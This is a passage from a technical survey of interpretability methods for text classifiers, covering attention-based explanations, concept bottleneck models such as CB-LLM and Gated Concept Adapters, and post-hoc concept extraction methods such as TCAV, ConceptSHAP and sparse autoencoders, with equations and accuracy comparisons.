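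That cancellation is also one reason attention weights may not be unique. Each of BERT's attention heads (the parallel attention operations within a layer) outputs a weighted sum of vectors that span at most 64 dimensions. With more than 65 tokens, some of these vectors are combinations of others, and infinitely many sets of positive weights that sum to 1 can give the same output. Shi and colleagues' pooling layer combines full hidden states of 768 numbers, so the same argument guarantees alternative weights only for texts of more than 769 tokens.

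### Where the question stands

The dispute is unsettled, but few researchers now defend raw attention weights as a sufficient explanation. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) calls the matter contested and notes that most of the evidence comes from classifiers with encoders rather than from models that generate text. Lopardo and colleagues derived exact formulas for a one-layer attention classifier and prefer gradient-based methods and LIME to attention. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that inspecting weights without intervening cannot establish causes, and cites ablations in which the heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important.

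*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) names attention rollout and relevance propagation as standard alternatives to the plain attention map for Transformers. Attention rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, to account for the part of a token's vector that passes through unchanged, and multiplies the results across layers. This traces information back to the input tokens and so accounts for some of the mixing, but it gives the same scores for every class. Relevance propagation starts from the score of one class and distributes it backwards through the network, keeping the total constant at each layer. Its scores therefore depend directly on the class, whereas those of Shi and colleagues depend on it only through how the texts are grouped.

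Attention is still used where people need a readable explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents the most-attended sentences of a court case as the explanation for the laws a model selects. It also removes those sentences and checks whether the predictions change, which tests the explanation more directly than agreement with naive Bayes does.

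Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, instead trains a small network to turn attention into importance scores. For each token, the network receives 24 weights from BERT's last layer, which cover attention in both directions between the token and the marker at the start of the text. It learns which patterns in these weights match the words that people would highlight. On film-review sentences, its F1 score against human highlights was 0.398, compared with 0.350 for the best established method. Mihaila defends human highlights as the standard, arguing that deleting words creates unnatural texts and that a network may compensate for the missing words. But agreement with human highlights measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

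## Classifiers built with a concept layer

The network built by Shi and colleagues has no table of weights between concepts and classes, so its concept scores cannot show which class a concept supports. A concept bottleneck is a classifier designed to include such a table. It turns a text into a short list of concept activations and computes every class score from those activations alone, usually with a single linear layer. Its developers present that layer's weights as the global explanation.

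These weights are exact, but the left half of the diagram, from text to concept activations, is harder to explain. The source of the concepts largely determines how a text is converted into activations and what those activations mean.

### The basic design and its need for labels

Koh and colleagues proposed the design in 2020 for classifying images. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) applies it to text in three steps. An encoder turns the text into a hidden state $h$, a small network $p$ turns $h$ into concept activations, and a classifier computes the label from them. If the classifier is linear, the last two steps are

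$$c_j = p_j(h), \qquad z_k = b_k + \sum_j c_j\,W_{j,k}$$

The second equation corresponds to the right-hand table of the simple two-table model, the one that links concepts to classes. A Transformer replaces the left-hand table, which links tokens to concepts. With BERT, 12 concepts and the four classes of AG News, a reader can inspect the 48 concept-class weights, but BERT uses 110 million parameters to compute the concepts.

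In its original form, the design needs a label for every concept in every training text, on top of the class label. In restaurant reviews, for example, the concept "Food" can be positive, negative or unknown. Training then minimizes two errors together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the concept errors count. Such labels settle what a concept means before the classifier learns it, which is a real advantage. They are also expensive, and few datasets have them. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, could test bottlenecks with labelled concepts on only three of their seven datasets. Most work on text therefore looks for concepts elsewhere.

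### Early designs: excerpts and phrases

One early answer was to let the classifier find its concepts in short stretches of text. Bouchacourt and Denoyer (2019), in *EDUCE*, fix only the number of concepts, which is ten in their news experiments. For each concept $j$, a recurrent network reads the whole text and picks the first and last word of one excerpt $s_j$, about three to ten words long. The model averages the word vectors $e(w)$ of the excerpt, which stay fixed during training, and a learned vector $r_j$ turns the average into the probability that the concept is present:

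$$p_j = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{|s_j|}\sum_{w \in s_j} r_j^\top e(w)\Big), \qquad c_j \in \{0,1\}, \qquad z_k = \sum_j c_j\,W_{j,k}$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model sets $c_j$ to 1 with probability $p_j$ and to 0 otherwise, and a linear layer without a bias term computes the logits.

This design is unusually readable. The number $r_j^\top e(w)$ links a token to a concept and is the same in every text, so context affects only which words enter the excerpt. Ten binary concepts allow at most 1,024 different inputs to the last layer. That layer has no constant term, so a text with no concepts present gets the same probability for every class.

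EDUCE uses no concept labels, so minimizing the class error alone does not stop a concept from collecting unrelated excerpts. Bouchacourt and Denoyer train a second classifier that predicts the concept from the excerpt, and they add its error to the loss. Because gradients cannot pass through the random sampling of excerpts, training uses the loss as a reinforcement signal. When they trained a fresh classifier on the finished model's AG News excerpts, it identified the right concept 78% of the time, compared with 31% for a model trained without the extra term. Adding the term lowered the model's accuracy by 0.7 points.

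On film-review sentences, three of EDUCE's concepts appeared mostly in positive texts and one mostly in negative texts, and the class weights matched this pattern. The excerpts assigned to these concepts consisted mostly of words that annotators had marked as positive or negative, although EDUCE was not given those annotations.

*SelfExplain* uses phrases as its concepts and finds them with a parser. A local layer scores each phrase by comparing its vector with that of the whole text. The "global" layer stores all the phrases in the training set. For a new text, it retrieves the five or ten phrases whose vectors are most similar to the text's vector. For a review that praises the soup, it might retrieve "great food" and "excellent taste".

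The explanations in *SelfExplain* are global only in the sense that their phrases come from the whole training set. Each text gets its own list of phrases, and no table of weights connects phrases to classes. An ordinary final layer computes the label from the document vector, without using the phrases. They affect only training, through two additional losses that are lower when the phrases also predict the label. The phrases are retrieved by cosine similarity, which measures resemblance rather than influence, although *SelfExplain* describes them as the most influential ones. Because the phrases don't constrain the prediction, there was little accuracy to lose, and RoBERTa went from 94.8% to 95.1% on the SST-2 sentiment data.

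### Concepts proposed by language models

Large language models offered a substitute for human annotators. In *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) use GPT-4 to invent the concepts and measure them. Their Text Bottleneck Model gives each text a category for each concept, such as "service" or "food quality" in a review, and a linear layer computes the label from these categories. According to *ClinStructor* (2025), a paper on clinical notes, in each round of training the developer fits the linear layer, collects the texts with the highest loss, and has the language model extract more concepts from them.

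The method needs no human labels, and its concepts start out as written descriptions, so nobody has to guess names for them afterwards. But GPT-4 has to read every text, including each new one at prediction time. The evaluation used only about 250 texts per dataset. *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho et al., 2025) argues that the result is not strictly a concept bottleneck, because a separate language model detects the concepts. The weights on the right of the diagram are exact, but the left side relies on unexplained judgements by GPT-4, which is much larger than the classifier it replaces.

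Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, tried to avoid the labelling cost. By their count, labelling the DBpedia topic dataset this way would take 266,560,000 queries, one for each pair of 560,000 texts and 476 concepts. In their model, CB-LLM, ChatGPT only proposes the concepts, with one prompt per class. For AG News it proposed 216. A sentence-embedding model $E$, which gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, then scores each concept description $d_j$ against each text $x$:

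$$s_j(x) = E(d_j)^\top E(x)$$

These scores are rough, so a correction step uses the class label $y$ of the text:

$$\tilde{s}_j(x) = \begin{cases} s_j(x) & \text{if } s_j(x) > 0 \text{ and ChatGPT proposed concept } j \text{ for class } y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Training adjusts the encoder and the concept layer until the activations resemble the corrected scores. The model then sets negative activations to zero, and the developers fit a linear layer with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.

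The correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.5% on AG News and from 93.1% to 98.1% on Yelp reviews. It also changes what the activations mean. If an article about the sale of a football club is labelled Business, every concept proposed for Sports gets a target of zero, however much football the article contains. Only the correct class's concepts have positive targets, so the layer learns to predict the class along with the concepts, which makes leakage more likely. A large weight from a concept to its own class then partly reflects how the prompt matched concepts to classes.

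Bhan and colleagues designed CT-CBM to find the smallest set of concepts sufficient for the classification task. The method starts from a fine-tuned classifier. A language model with 9 billion parameters tags every text with topics, and clustering merges the tags into about 100 candidate concepts. Each candidate's direction in the space of hidden states is the average hidden state of the texts that contain it minus the average of those that don't.

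A candidate's score is its importance multiplied by the F1 score with which its direction detects the concept in held-out texts. Importance is the extent to which the direction lines up with what drives the classifier's predictions. It is measured with integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up gradients along the path from a neutral input to the actual one. The concept layer starts with high-scoring candidates that together cover at least 99% of the training texts, and it grows from round to round.

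To decide when to stop, they train the model in each round both with and without a parallel connection around the concepts:

$$z_k = \sum_j c_j\,W_{j,k} + r_k(h)$$

The residual term $r_k(h)$ reads the hidden state directly and has no interpretation. It absorbs information that would otherwise leak into the concept activations, and the improvement it brings shows how much the concepts still miss. Bhan and colleagues stop adding concepts and discard the residual once the classifier performs 95% as well without it as with it. On AG News they needed 12 concepts to reach this point, while the methods they compared against used 41.

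This rule is lenient, since it would count a concept model with 87.4% accuracy as complete if the residual model had 92%. Concept detection is a bigger concern. On AG News, the concept layer detected its concepts with an F1 score of 74.5 when a language model had labelled every concept separately, but only 52.1 with CT-CBM's own tags, which take less computation to produce. With the lower score, an active concept is weak evidence that the text contains what the concept's name describes.

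Bhan and colleagues also draw the three-column diagram. Its right-hand lines are the weights $W_{j,k}$, which the classifier uses directly. The researchers estimate the left-hand lines afterwards by computing integrated gradients from each concept back to the tokens and averaging them over texts.

An existing catalogue can also supply the concepts. Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, search Wikipedia's category graph for the 100 categories along which the hidden states of texts vary most. Their layer replaces a hidden state with its similarity to each category, then rebuilds a hidden state from these 100 numbers. The method needs no concept labels, and accuracy on AG News stayed at about 92%. But the rebuilt state then passes through another Transformer layer and a non-linear classifier, so there is no single weight between a category and a class to report. Zheng, Liu and Chen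 (2026), in *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification*, use a simpler model that predicts only from the similarity between texts and concepts, for tasks with only a handful of labelled examples.

### Concepts learned from the task

The remaining designs learn their concepts from class labels, as EDUCE did, but inside a Transformer. Sun, Wang and colleagues call theirs ECO-Concept. It has 20 concepts, each with a learned vector $g_j$, and uses slot attention, a mechanism from computer vision in which the concepts compete for each token:

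$$A_{t,j} = \phi_j\!\left(\frac{(W_q\,g_j)^\top (W_k\,h_t)}{\sqrt{D}}\right), \qquad c_j = \sum_t A_{t,j}, \qquad z_k = \sum_j c_j\,W_{j,k}$$

Here $D$ is the length of the vectors, $W_q$ and $W_k$ are learned matrices, and $\phi$ is a version of softmax that runs over the concepts and sets many of its outputs to exactly zero. Each token's weight is divided among the concepts, so a concept's activation is roughly a count of the tokens that belong to it. In Shi and colleagues' network, each unit's weight was instead divided among the tokens of a text.

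The last two equations are the same as those of the two-table model, except that $A_{t,j}$ depends on the token's context. For any single text, the links and weights add up exactly to the logits.

One term in the loss rewards similarity among the texts that most strongly activate a concept, and another pushes different concepts apart. A second training phase adds a language model as judge. GPT-4o writes a summary from a concept's ten strongest examples, and a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, uses it to highlight the matching words in up to 100 other texts. The loss then increases with the squared difference between these highlights and the concept's own attention, with more weight on important concepts. If GPT-4o finds no meaning in a concept, the target for the concept's attention is zero.

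This rewards concepts that a language model can put into words. It seems to help readers, though it doesn't make the encoder any easier to follow. On AG News, people guessed the model's output correctly 71% of the time without an explanation and 87% of the time with one. Only 14 of the 20 AG News concepts ended up with a clear meaning. Every token, even a comma, has to give its full weight to some concept, which may be why a few concepts collect tokens that fit nowhere else.

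*Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) presents CLARITY, a model that uses excerpts, as EDUCE does. It selects a stretch of the text, maps it to concept activations, and predicts the class from those activations. Its loss penalizes classification errors, scattered selections, similar concepts, and too much selected text or concept activation. CLARITY also has an optional skip connection from the encoder to the classifier. If this connection stays on, the concept weights no longer account for the whole class score. CT-CBM discards its equivalent connection before use.

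### Gated Concept Adapters, from token to class

Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) describe the most detailed design of this kind in *Gated Concept Adapters*. They attach it to RoBERTa to classify emotions and news topics, and to ModernBERT, a more recent encoder, to classify toxic comments. The encoder runs as usual, and a small module (an adapter) at each layer reads the hidden states. Class scores depend only on the adapters' outputs.

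At layer $\ell$, the adapter compresses the hidden state $h_t^{(\ell)}$ of each token to a few numbers, sets the negative ones to zero, and expands the result into raw concept activations. RoBERTa has 12 layers with 56 concepts each, 672 in all. With constants left out,

$$\hat{c}_t^{(\ell)} = W_\uparrow^{(\ell)}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_\downarrow^{(\ell)} h_t^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Compression keeps the adapter from simply copying the hidden state. A gate between 0 and 1 then scales each activation:

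$$g_t^{(\ell)} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{W_g^{(\ell)}\,\hat{c}_t^{(\ell)}}{\tau}\right), \qquad c_t^{(\ell)} = g_t^{(\ell)} \odot \hat{c}_t^{(\ell)}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entrywise multiplication, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the gates open and close. A gate can block a concept for one token and let it through for the next.

Attention pooling combines the tokens. It computes the weights from the gated concepts instead of the hidden states, and all 56 concepts of a layer share them:

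$$\alpha_t^{(\ell)} = \frac{\exp\big(w_s^{(\ell)\top} c_t^{(\ell)}\big)}{\sum_\tau \exp\big(w_s^{(\ell)\top} c_\tau^{(\ell)}\big)}, \qquad c^{(\ell)} = \sum_t \alpha_t^{(\ell)}\,c_t^{(\ell)}$$

In the sum, $\tau$ runs over the tokens. The next step mixes the layers. A small network scores each layer's summary $c^{(\ell)}$ for each class $k$, and a softmax over the layers turns the scores into weights $a_{k,\ell}$. The classifier averages the 12 summaries with these weights and applies the class weights to the result:

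$$z_k = b_k + \sum_j W_{j,k} \sum_\ell a_{k,\ell}\,c_j^{(\ell)} = b_k + \sum_\ell \sum_t \sum_j a_{k,\ell}\;\alpha_t^{(\ell)}\;c_{t,j}^{(\ell)}\;W_{j,k}$$

The right-hand form is the complete chain, in which each term is one token's contribution, through one concept at one layer, to the logit of one class.

In the text "coach praises", "coach" might have a raw activation of 2 and a gate of 0.9 for one concept at one layer, which multiply to 1.8. "Praises" might have a raw activation of 0.5 and a gate of 0.2, which multiply to 0.1. If pooling weights the words 0.8 and 0.2, the layer's summary for the concept is 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.46. With a layer weight of 0.7 and a class weight of 2 for Sports, the concept adds 0.7 × 1.46 × 2 = 2.04 to the Sports logit at this layer, of which 2.02 comes from "coach".

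Only $W_{j,k}$ is constant in this chain. The gates, pooling weights and layer weights change with every text, so a dataset-wide link in a global table has to be an average. The layer weights also depend on the concepts, so deleting a concept shifts them, and the logit may change by more or less than the concept's term in the sum.

Each class has 56 weights, one per concept position, and all 12 layers share them. Concept 5 at layer 2 and concept 5 at layer 11 therefore have the same weight for Sports, even though they come from separate adapters and can respond to quite different things. Activations can also be negative, and a negative activation times a negative weight supports the class, so a weight of −2 doesn't necessarily mean that the concept counts against the class.

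Reading from every layer helps because it includes the early layers, whose links are somewhat safer to interpret as links from the words themselves. Brunner and colleagues found that hidden states in BERT retain more of their own token in early layers than in late ones. The end-to-end emotion model used early, middle and late layers for different labels.

Training uses no concept labels. In addition to the classification error, the loss has six terms that shape the concepts, and their weights vary by task.

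| Term | What it penalizes | Weight on emotions | Weight on AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Large activations | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| Exclusivity | Evidence spread over many concepts in one text | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Gate sparsity | Gates that stay open for most tokens | 0.0015 | 0.0025 |
| Orthogonality | Concepts that rise and fall together | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Coherence | Tokens with the same strongest concept but different activations | 0.00002 | 0.00005 |
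| Usage | Reliance on the same few concepts across texts and classes | 0 | 0.075 |

Ranjbar and colleagues trained the same architecture without these terms for comparison. On AG News, the average correlation between concepts was 0.45 without the terms and 0.20 with them, so the narrow layer alone produces a good deal of duplication. The researchers name the concepts only after training, and they use ablation to test whether the classifier relies on them.

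### What the constraint costs in accuracy

AG News is the only dataset that most of these designs share. The last column gives the accuracy of an unconstrained model from the same study. Training sets and preprocessing differ between studies, so accuracies are more comparable within a row than between rows.

| Design | Concepts | Annotation beyond class labels | Accuracy | Unconstrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
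| EDUCE | 10 | None | 87.5% | 92.1% (recurrent network) |
| CB-LLM | 216 | ChatGPT proposes concepts, an embedding model scores texts | 94.5% | 95.1% (RoBERTa) |
| CT-CBM | 12 | A language model labels the texts with concepts | 90.6% | 91.0% (BERT) |
| ECO-Concept | 20 | None in advance, language models judge the concepts during training | 94.1% | 94.1% (RoBERTa) |
| Gated Concept Adapters | 672 | None | 94.4% | 94.8% (RoBERTa) |

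EDUCE gave up a lot of accuracy to be readable. It did slightly worse on AG News than the logistic regression of Sada and colleagues, which got 88.4% and can be explained without concepts. The later designs lose less than a point. That is encouraging, but news topics are an easy case because a concept such as "sports events" is very close to a class.

Results are more mixed on harder tasks. CT-CBM did not lower the score on film genres, but on medical abstracts it lowered it from 62.7% to 56.7% with BERT and from 62.6% to 60.0% with the larger DeBERTa. ECO-Concept matched or slightly beat RoBERTa on all seven of its datasets, including film reviews (93.7% for both). On toxic comments, Gated Concept Adapters reached an F1 score of 0.708 for the main label, compared with 0.716 for plain ModernBERT. *Linearly-Interpretable Concept Embedding Models for Text Analysis* attributes the limits of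 concept bottlenecks partly to how little such a layer can express.

Performance drops most clearly on GoEmotions, a dataset of short comments that can each have several of 28 emotion labels. Ranjbar and colleagues measure macro-F1, the average of the labels' F1 scores, which gives rare and common emotions equal weight.

| Model on GoEmotions | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa, unconstrained | 0.523 |
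| Concept adapters on a RoBERTa already fine-tuned on emotions, then frozen | 0.509 |
| Concept adapters and encoder trained together | 0.459 |
| The same, without the six concept terms | 0.451 |
| Concept adapters on a frozen, general-purpose RoBERTa | 0.380 |

Training everything together lowers the score by 0.064. The model without the six concept terms did no better, so they don't explain the drop. It comes from the narrow path through the concept layer and mainly affects rare emotions. The eight labels with fewer than 100 test examples fell by 0.124 on average and account for more than half of the total drop. Some of these figures are unreliable (grief has six test examples), but the pattern makes sense if a small set of shared concepts has little room for evidence that matters in only a few texts.

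Fine-tuning the encoder first and then freezing it recovers most of the lost performance. The same kind of adapters reach only 0.380 on an encoder that was not trained on the emotion labels (last row of the table), which suggests that the encoder learns much of the distinction between emotions during fine-tuning. In this variant, that happens before any concept exists. The adapters then draw mostly on the late layers, where the hidden states are already arranged by label. Their weights accurately describe the classifier's new final stage, but reveal little about how the encoder recognized the emotion.

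## Extracting concepts from a classifier that is already trained

A concept layer may make a classifier less accurate. An analyst can avoid this by looking for concepts in the hidden states of a classifier that already works well. The resulting tables describe an approximation of that classifier, though, and a table can look neat even when the approximation is poor.

### The common recipe

The analyst first cuts the classifier at one layer. The part below the cut turns a text into a hidden state $h$, and the part above it, $F$, turns $h$ into logits. Running the lower part on $n$ texts gives $n$ hidden states, which form the rows of a matrix $H$. An algorithm then searches for $m$ directions $v_1,\dots,v_m$ in the same space, one per concept, so that a weighted sum of them comes close to every hidden state:

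$$h \approx \hat h = \sum_j c_j\,v_j, \qquad H \approx CV$$

The number $c_j$ is the activation of concept $j$ in the text. The matrix $C$ contains the activations for all texts, and the rows of $V$ are the directions.

Most methods that find concepts without labels have this form and differ only in their constraints, according to *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025). K-means clustering allows each text only one concept, principal component analysis requires the directions to be perpendicular, and non-negative matrix factorisation rules out negative numbers. Without such constraints, many pairs of $C$ and $V$ would have the same product, as with the two tables of a linear classifier. The concepts found therefore depend on the analyst's choice of constraint as well as on the classifier.

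To connect concepts to classes, the analyst feeds the rebuilt state $\hat h$ into $F$, changes one activation, and records how the logits move. This is simplest when the part above the cut is a single linear layer with a weight vector $\theta_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each class:

$$F_k(\hat h) = b_k + \sum_j c_j\,(\theta_k^\top v_j)$$

The concept-class weight is then $W_{j,k} = \theta_k^\top v_j$, which comes directly from the classifier's parameters. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) proves that in this case three ways of measuring a concept's contribution give the same number: adding the concept to an empty state, removing it from the full one, and multiplying its activation by the gradient. These contributions add up exactly to the rebuilt logit. If more layers lie above the cut, the three measures can disagree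 and their sums can differ from the logit.

Even in the linear case, the contributions explain the prediction from $\hat h$, which may differ from the prediction from $h$. Suppose a hidden state is (4, 3, 1), the concept directions are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), and their activations are 3 and 1. The rebuilt state is (4, 3, 0), which misses only 4% of the original's squared length. If the weights for Sports are (0.5, 0.5, 2), the concepts have weights of 1 and 0.5 and contribute 3 and 0.5, so the rebuilt logit is 3.5. The original logit is 5.5 because it also includes the third coordinate, which the concepts miss and which has the largest weight for Sports.

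Kůr and colleagues show that the root-mean-square gap between the two logits is at most the length of $\theta_k$ times the root-mean-square reconstruction error. In their tests on an image classifier cut just before its final layer, the gap was about a quarter of this limit, because most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that hardly affected the output.

Most work on text extracts concepts from a layer near the end of the network. *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Joty and colleagues, 2023) compared concepts from four depths of BERT. Concepts from late layers mostly matched a single class, while those from early layers mixed classes, and some of the early ones contained only nouns or only adjectives. Late concepts are therefore easier to connect to labels, but they may add little information beyond the class name.

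### Concepts that the analyst supplies

The best-known early method does not search for directions at all. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) for image classifiers. The analyst defines a concept by collecting examples of it, such as photographs of striped objects, along with a set of random photographs. A linear classifier learns to tell the hidden states of the two sets apart, and the vector perpendicular to its boundary becomes the concept's direction $v$. For each input $x$ of class $k$, TCAV then computes how fast the logit rises as the hidden state moves in that direction:

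$$S_k(x) = \nabla F_k\big(h(x)\big)^\top v$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which $S_k(x)$ is positive. A score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras means that the zebra logit would rise for 90% of the zebra photographs, even if only slightly.

Any collection of examples, even a random one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

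Because the score does not measure the size of the effect, it gives little information when the cut comes right before a linear layer. The gradient there is $\theta_k$ for every input, so the score has to be 0 or 1. A bigger limitation for a global explanation is that someone has to think of each concept first. An analyst who tests only "job titles in sport" and "match scores" will learn nothing about a classifier's reliance on the name of a news agency.

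### Concepts as non-negative parts

Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *COCKATIEL*, find concepts automatically by adapting a method for images. They take the texts that a classifier assigned to one class, either whole or split into sentences of at least six words, and collect their hidden states near the output. They then factorise the matrix of hidden states, allowing no negative entries on either side:

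$$\min_{C \ge 0,\; V \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert H - CV \rVert_F^2$$

Because no entry is negative, concepts can only add to the hidden state and cannot cancel each other out. This encourages solutions in which many entries are zero and each concept covers a recognisable part of the data. Jourdan and colleagues named the concepts they found in film reviews by hand, using labels such as "boring/stupid movie".

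The factorisation needs hidden states without negative entries, which an ordinary RoBERTa does not produce at this point in the network. Jourdan and colleagues added a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, to the classification head and then fine-tuned the model. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) similarly fine-tuned two models to have positive hidden states. A standard RoBERTa classifier would therefore have to be modified and retrained first, which partly defeats the purpose of a post-hoc method.

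Factorising one class at a time also produces a separate set of concepts for each class. The diagram then has no shared middle column, so a reader cannot see one concept supporting Sports and opposing Business. *ConSim* therefore factorises all classes together into one concept space.

COCKATIEL measures importance with total Sobol indices, a tool from sensitivity analysis. It multiplies the activation of each concept by a random factor $M_j$, rebuilds the hidden states, and records the class output $Y$. The index of concept $j$ is

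$$S_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid \text{all factors except } M_j)\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

The numerator is the average variance that remains when only $M_j$ varies. A concept that the classifier ignores scores close to 0. A concept that matters only in combination with others still scores above 0, which it might not do with a simple derivative.

However, these indices are not concept-class weights. If two concepts contribute $3M_1 + M_2$ to a logit, and the random factors are independent and equally variable, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1, so a contribution three times as large gets an index nine times as large. The indices would be the same for $-3M_1 + M_2$, so they rank concepts but don't show whether each one raises or lowers the logit.

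### Scoring a set by what it recovers

A list of individually important concepts may still leave out most of what a classifier uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, address this by scoring the whole set. Their method, usually known as ConceptSHAP, divides a text into parts and takes the dot product of each part's hidden state with each concept vector. Values below a threshold become zero. A small two-layer network $D$ then rebuilds the hidden states from these activations, and the unchanged upper part of the classifier makes a prediction from them. With $a_0$ for the accuracy of random guessing, the completeness of a set $S$ of concepts is

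$$\eta(S) = \frac{\text{accuracy from the concepts in } S \;-\; a_0}{\text{accuracy of the original classifier} \;-\; a_0}$$

In a test on film reviews, the classifier was 90% accurate and four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. With two equally common classes, this means predictions from the concepts alone would be about 88.8% accurate.

Completeness compares accuracies on the true labels, so it doesn't guarantee that the individual predictions match. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of texts. Kůr and colleagues instead compare the concepts' output with the classifier's own output, which is closer to testing whether the concepts explain the classifier.

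Yeh and colleagues train the concept vectors and $D$ together to predict the labels. A regularisation term pushes different vectors apart and pulls each vector towards the parts of texts most similar to it, so that a reader can recognise a theme.

The importance of a concept is its Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the members of a group. For $m$ concepts,

$$s_j = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, j} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{j\}) - \eta(S)\big]$$

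This is the average gain in completeness from adding concept $j$, taken over all possible orders of adding the concepts. Yeh and colleagues use an exclusive-or classifier to show why scoring each concept alone is not enough. With two concepts, the classifier outputs yes when exactly one is present. If the concepts are independent and each occurs half the time, knowing only one leaves the prediction at chance, so its completeness is 0, while both together have a completeness of 1. Adding a concept therefore raises completeness by 0 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes second, so each concept gets a share of 0.5.

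For the film reviews, the shares were 0.280 and 0.306 for two concepts with mostly negative phrases, and 0.174 and 0.141 for two with mostly positive ones. They should add up to 0.97, but the published figures add up to 0.90, perhaps because of an approximation in the calculation. Yeh and colleagues also compute shares for each class by measuring completeness only on that class's texts. These are also shares of recovered accuracy, so a concept with a large share for a class doesn't necessarily raise that class's logit.

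These shares also differ from the strength of a concept's effect. Yeh and colleagues added five typical phrases of one concept to the end of every test review. Phrases like "wasting my time" lowered the average prediction score from 0.516 to 0.103, while phrases of the concept with the largest share lowered it only to 0.364. They suspect that the concept with the largest share helps to recognise mildly negative reviews that the other concept misses, which would give it a large share even though its phrases are weaker evidence.

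### Rewarding concepts for their effect

Zhao and colleagues object that concepts can have high completeness even if they only correlate with what the classifier uses. When they removed concepts that earlier methods had found in BERT and T5, the models' output often barely changed.

Their own method, HI-Concept, keeps the structure of ConceptSHAP and adds two terms to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} + \lambda_e\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{enc}} + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cau}}$$

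The first term penalises differences between the class probabilities from the rebuilt hidden state and those from the original. This improves on ConceptSHAP, which trains on the true labels. The second is the regularisation term of Yeh and colleagues. The third is the squared error between the original and rebuilt hidden states. The last one rewards concepts whose removal changes the class probabilities $P$:

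$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cau}} = -\sum_{x}\sum_{j} \Big|\, P\big(D(c(x))\big) - P\big(D(c(x) \text{ with } c_j = 0)\big) \Big|$$

Here $x$ runs over the training texts and $j$ over the concepts chosen for removal. Minimising the negative sum maximises the change.

The extra term increases the effect of removing a concept, as intended. When Zhao and colleagues extracted ten concepts from BERT on AG News, removing one changed the share of recovered predictions by an average of 10.5 percentage points with the term and 3.0 without it. With all ten concepts, the rebuilt hidden states led to BERT's own label for 99.9% of texts in both cases.

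It's less clear that the larger effect comes from BERT. Zhao and colleagues train $D$ on the same objective as the concepts, so $D$ can learn to produce a very different hidden state whenever an activation is missing. On AG News with T5, removing one of the ten concepts changed the share of recovered predictions by 52 points on average. Ten separate properties of news articles are unlikely to each matter that much for telling four topics apart, so it seems more likely that $D$ had come to depend on all ten activations. The experiment establishes a causal effect on the combination of $D$ and the classifier's upper part, but the original classifier doesn't contain $D$.

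### A sparse autoencoder for whole texts

*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) combines this kind of training with a sparse autoencoder. This network turns a hidden state into a longer list of numbers, called features, of which only a few can be active, and rebuilds the hidden state from those few. Sparse autoencoders usually process each token separately. For example, the one Kerrigan and colleagues trained for their AG News tool, SAEfarer, represents each token by 8 active features out of 6,144.

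ClassifSAE, the method of Le Bail and colleagues, processes one hidden state per text. In BERT this is the state of the special marker at the start. Models that generate text, such as Llama, get a prompt that contains the article and a numbered list of classes and answer with a number, so the relevant state is that of the last token before the answer. The cut comes after the second-to-last Transformer block in these models, and just before the classification head in BERT. The autoencoder computes

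$$c = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,c + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the concept directions. Le Bail and colleagues use $K = 10$ and twice as many features as the hidden state has numbers, which makes 1,536 for BERT. The basic loss is the reconstruction error, divided by the error from always guessing the mean hidden state $\bar h$ of the batch:

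$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \frac{\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The auxiliary term keeps features from becoming permanently inactive.

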